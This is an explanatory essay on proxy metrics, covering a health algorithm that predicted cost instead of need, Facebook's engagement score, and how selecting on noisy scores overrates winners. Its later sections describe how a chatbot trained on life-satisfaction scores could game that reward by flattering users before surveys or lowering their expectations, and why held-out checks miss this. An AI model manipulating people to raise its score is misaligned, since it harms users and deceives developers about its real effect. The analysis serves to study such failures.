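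The program was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Cost seemed a sensible proxy because sick people generally cost more and insurers' records contain costs for everyone. The program predicted costs well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs.

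At the cutoff for automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because they found it harder to get care and were treated differently when they got it. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated their need, even though the program did not use race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

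They then trained three models in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each one predicted.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs found in its top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

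The models differed modestly in overall accuracy, but the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

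Doctors' judgment had corrected very little of the racial gap in enrolment. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

New York regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the program, to stop using it or show that it was sound, and the company defended it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Researchers still use the case to test remedies. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that could identify cost as the biased target from only 1,024 patients' records. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines which inputs a model should use when its target is biased. Adding information can make such a model worse.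 For example, knowing that someone lives next to a clinic may improve a forecast of their costs but make it a worse guide to how ill they are.

A US rule (Federal Register, 2024) includes a section against discrimination through tools that support patient care decisions. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* explains that hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify their uses of such tools, but questions how firmly the government would enforce this. In June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services said it would keep enforcing the rule's protections against racial discrimination after a court struck down the parts on gender identity.

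Later in the year, however, HHS stopped using "disparate impact" to identify discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law on race in federally funded programmes, as KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, whatever anyone intended. The cost-predicting program fits that description, so a complaint like the one it prompted has probably become harder to bring under Title VI.

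### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank posts differently to strengthen people's relationships and improve their wellbeing. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends, and said he expected time on the site to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used leaked company documents to show a second motive. People were commenting and posting less, and staff feared that they would eventually leave. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports that the company settled on the new score for ranking posts quickly, in December 2017.

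The score, called meaningful social interactions, gave a post points for what people did with it:

- 1 point for a like
- 5 points for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text
- 30 points for a substantial comment, message or reshare

Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Emoji counted for more than likes because Facebook took them as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

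Without the multipliers, a photo of a new baby with 100 likes and five long comments would earn 100 + 150 = 250 points. A post that started an argument, with 20 likes, 40 angry faces and 30 long comments, would earn 20 + 200 + 900 = 1,120. The formula did not measure whether anyone was glad to have taken part.

Some of what Zuckerberg promised happened. Time on the site fell, and users found posts from people close to them more meaningful. The company also made progress on its business aims, as the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Internal researchers found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. Publishers and politicians had also learned what the score rewarded. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led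 it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

Facebook used to boost posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. In spring 2020, it stopped doing this for posts about politics and health, and staff wanted to extend the change to other subjects. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning the company's score for "meaningful social interactions". A change meant to fix the score's faults could therefore go ahead only if it did not materially lower the score. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. In January 2025, its parent company, by then called Meta, announced that it would bring more political content back into people's feeds.

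Petersen and Bor (2021), in *Actually, Facebook isn't making people angrier. Some people are just jerks*, blame users' own motives, arguing that people share disinformation to hurt the other side. Nieman Lab also conceded that divisive posts might have increased without the new ranking. These are good reasons not to blame the score for political anger in general, but they are a weaker defence of the score itself, because if some users enjoy a fight, a formula that gives 30 points per comment will rank the posts they fight over higher.

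There is much less evidence about wellbeing, which was the stated aim. *Positive AI* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) points out that there was no public assessment of the change and relays a criticism that Facebook did not involve the people affected. The leaked research covers what people saw and how they rated their feeds, so outsiders can't tell whether users' satisfaction with life rose or fell.

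### What selection does to an imperfect score

Picking the option with the highest score also tends to pick one that the score overrates. Imagine that a company tries 1,000 versions of a chatbot on 400 randomly assigned users each, and keeps the version whose users report the highest life satisfaction. Life satisfaction has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so chance alone makes the group averages vary with a standard deviation of 2 / √400 = 0.1. Assume that the versions' true effects vary by the same amount, and that effects and errors are independent and follow bell curves. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences:

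reliability = 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.5

expected true gain = reliability × gain in score

The scores have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14. On average, the best of 1,000 will score 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so it will appear to add 0.46 points but really add half of that, 0.23.

| Versions tested | Apparent gain of the winner | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
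| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

This shortfall is disappointing but not dangerous, because the true gain keeps growing as the company tests more versions. Even with perfect measurement, the best of 1,000 versions would add only 0.32 points. A company that understood the formula could get a fair estimate of the true gain by halving the apparent one.

Testing more versions can leave users worse off when large errors are much more common than in a bell curve, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. Suppose one version in 500 has a habit that adds a full point to people's answers but does them no good, such as flattering them just before the survey. Among 10 versions, there is only a 2% chance that any has the habit, and the winner's true gain still averages about 0.11. Among 1,000, the chance is 86%, and a version with the habit will almost always win if there is one.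 The winner's average true gain falls to about 0.06, so users are worse off than if the company had tested only 10.

In this example the trick is always worth one point. If a longer search keeps finding bigger tricks while true effects still follow a bell curve, the winning version's expected benefit falls back towards that of a version chosen at random.

Larger samples reduce only random error. With 4,000 users per version, reliability would rise to 0.91, but the flattering version would still win. The hospital estimate was also very precise, because it drew on 3.7 million patients, but it measured the wrong thing.

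### When the system talks to the people who answer

A chatbot might talk every day to the person whose life-satisfaction score its developers are using to train it, and so could influence that score. No drug company could have had that kind of access to the 3,395 people whose interviews set the UK's old health weights.

Take a nurse who rates her life 5 out of 10, mostly because she hates her ward. A chatbot could help her find a better job, and her score might rise to 7 because her life had improved. It could also get her to 7 by changing how she answers:

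- **Expectations.** It persuades her that nursing is like this everywhere, so she stops hoping for better.
- **Comparisons.** It often brings up people who are worse off, and she begins to measure her life against theirs.
- **Scale use.** It mentions that most people who are getting by would call themselves a 7.

The remark about the scale changes only the number. The other two are harder to judge. A nurse who stops comparing herself with an impossible ideal may feel better every day, and therapists help people do this for good reasons. But if a ward she would have liked had vacancies, she has lost something by becoming content where she is, and the survey cannot measure that loss. A developer can't solve this by forbidding a chatbot to influence people's outlook, because good advice also influences it.

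Such a system can learn to mislead without being designed to. Training strengthens whatever habits are followed by higher scores, and a person's outlook can change much sooner than they can find a new job. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that because wellbeing changes slowly and optimisation is fast, an algorithm can at best pursue what feels good in the moment. That is too strong if developers can predict later wellbeing, but optimisation does push towards short-term feelings.

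All this is an inference, because none of the chatbot trials described earlier trained a system on life satisfaction, so they could not have shown one learning to shift people's answers. But it is plausible, because one trial found that a sycophantic chatbot left its users less satisfied with their real-life social contact. Friends may have seemed like harder work compared with a chatbot that always agrees, which would mean that users' standard of comparison had changed. Their conversations with friends may also have got worse, and the satisfaction score cannot separate the two explanations.

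Nobody knows how large such an effect would be, though even a small one would add up to many spurious WELLBYs across millions of users.

### How far separate checks help

Developers don't have to rely on one survey. They could combine several measures, keep some surveys out of training and use them only for checking, and question people again months later. These precautions address different errors, and some work well.

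**Several measures** help if their errors are independent. When each of k measures has reliability r, their average has reliability:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Four measures that each have a reliability of 0.5 therefore have a combined reliability of 0.8. But a nurse who has lowered her expectations will probably give higher answers about her job, her mood and her life as a whole. If half of the error variance in every measure comes from a shared source like this, the combined reliability of four measures is only 0.62, and adding more measures could not raise it above 0.67.

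It is better to add a measure that does not depend on the same person's judgment. Obermeyer and colleagues could see what was wrong with the cost target because they also had diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. For the nurse, a developer might use sickness absence records. But there is no equivalent of a blood test for how well someone's life is going, and van der Maden and colleagues describe research on how behaviour relates to reported wellbeing as limited and inconclusive. Records can also become less reliable once rewards depend on them. A count of chronic conditions would be a worse guide to illness if clinics were paid for each one they recorded.

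**Surveys kept out of training** are very good at correcting for luck. Testing the winning chatbot on new users would show that it adds about 0.23 points, not 0.46. But this protection weakens as the company tests more versions. If a useless version has a 5% chance of passing the check, and the company submits 20 useless versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. By then the company is also selecting versions by whether they pass the check. Testing on new users would also fail to detect the flattering version, because it would flatter them too.

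**Delayed follow-up** can detect effects that fade, probably including the effect of flattery before a survey. It is less useful for detecting changes that last. A nurse who has given up looking for another ward may still rate her life satisfaction 7 a year later. Vignettes might show that she now uses the scale differently, but not that she never applied for another job.

Delay is also a problem. Van der Maden and colleagues expect managers who report every quarter to lose patience with wellbeing projects before the results arrive. Facebook's own surveys, however, picked up users' complaints within months of the 2018 change, and the company still took until 2020 to alter the ranking of political and health posts. The memo suggests that Facebook held off on a wider fix because it expected to lose engagement, which another survey would not have changed.
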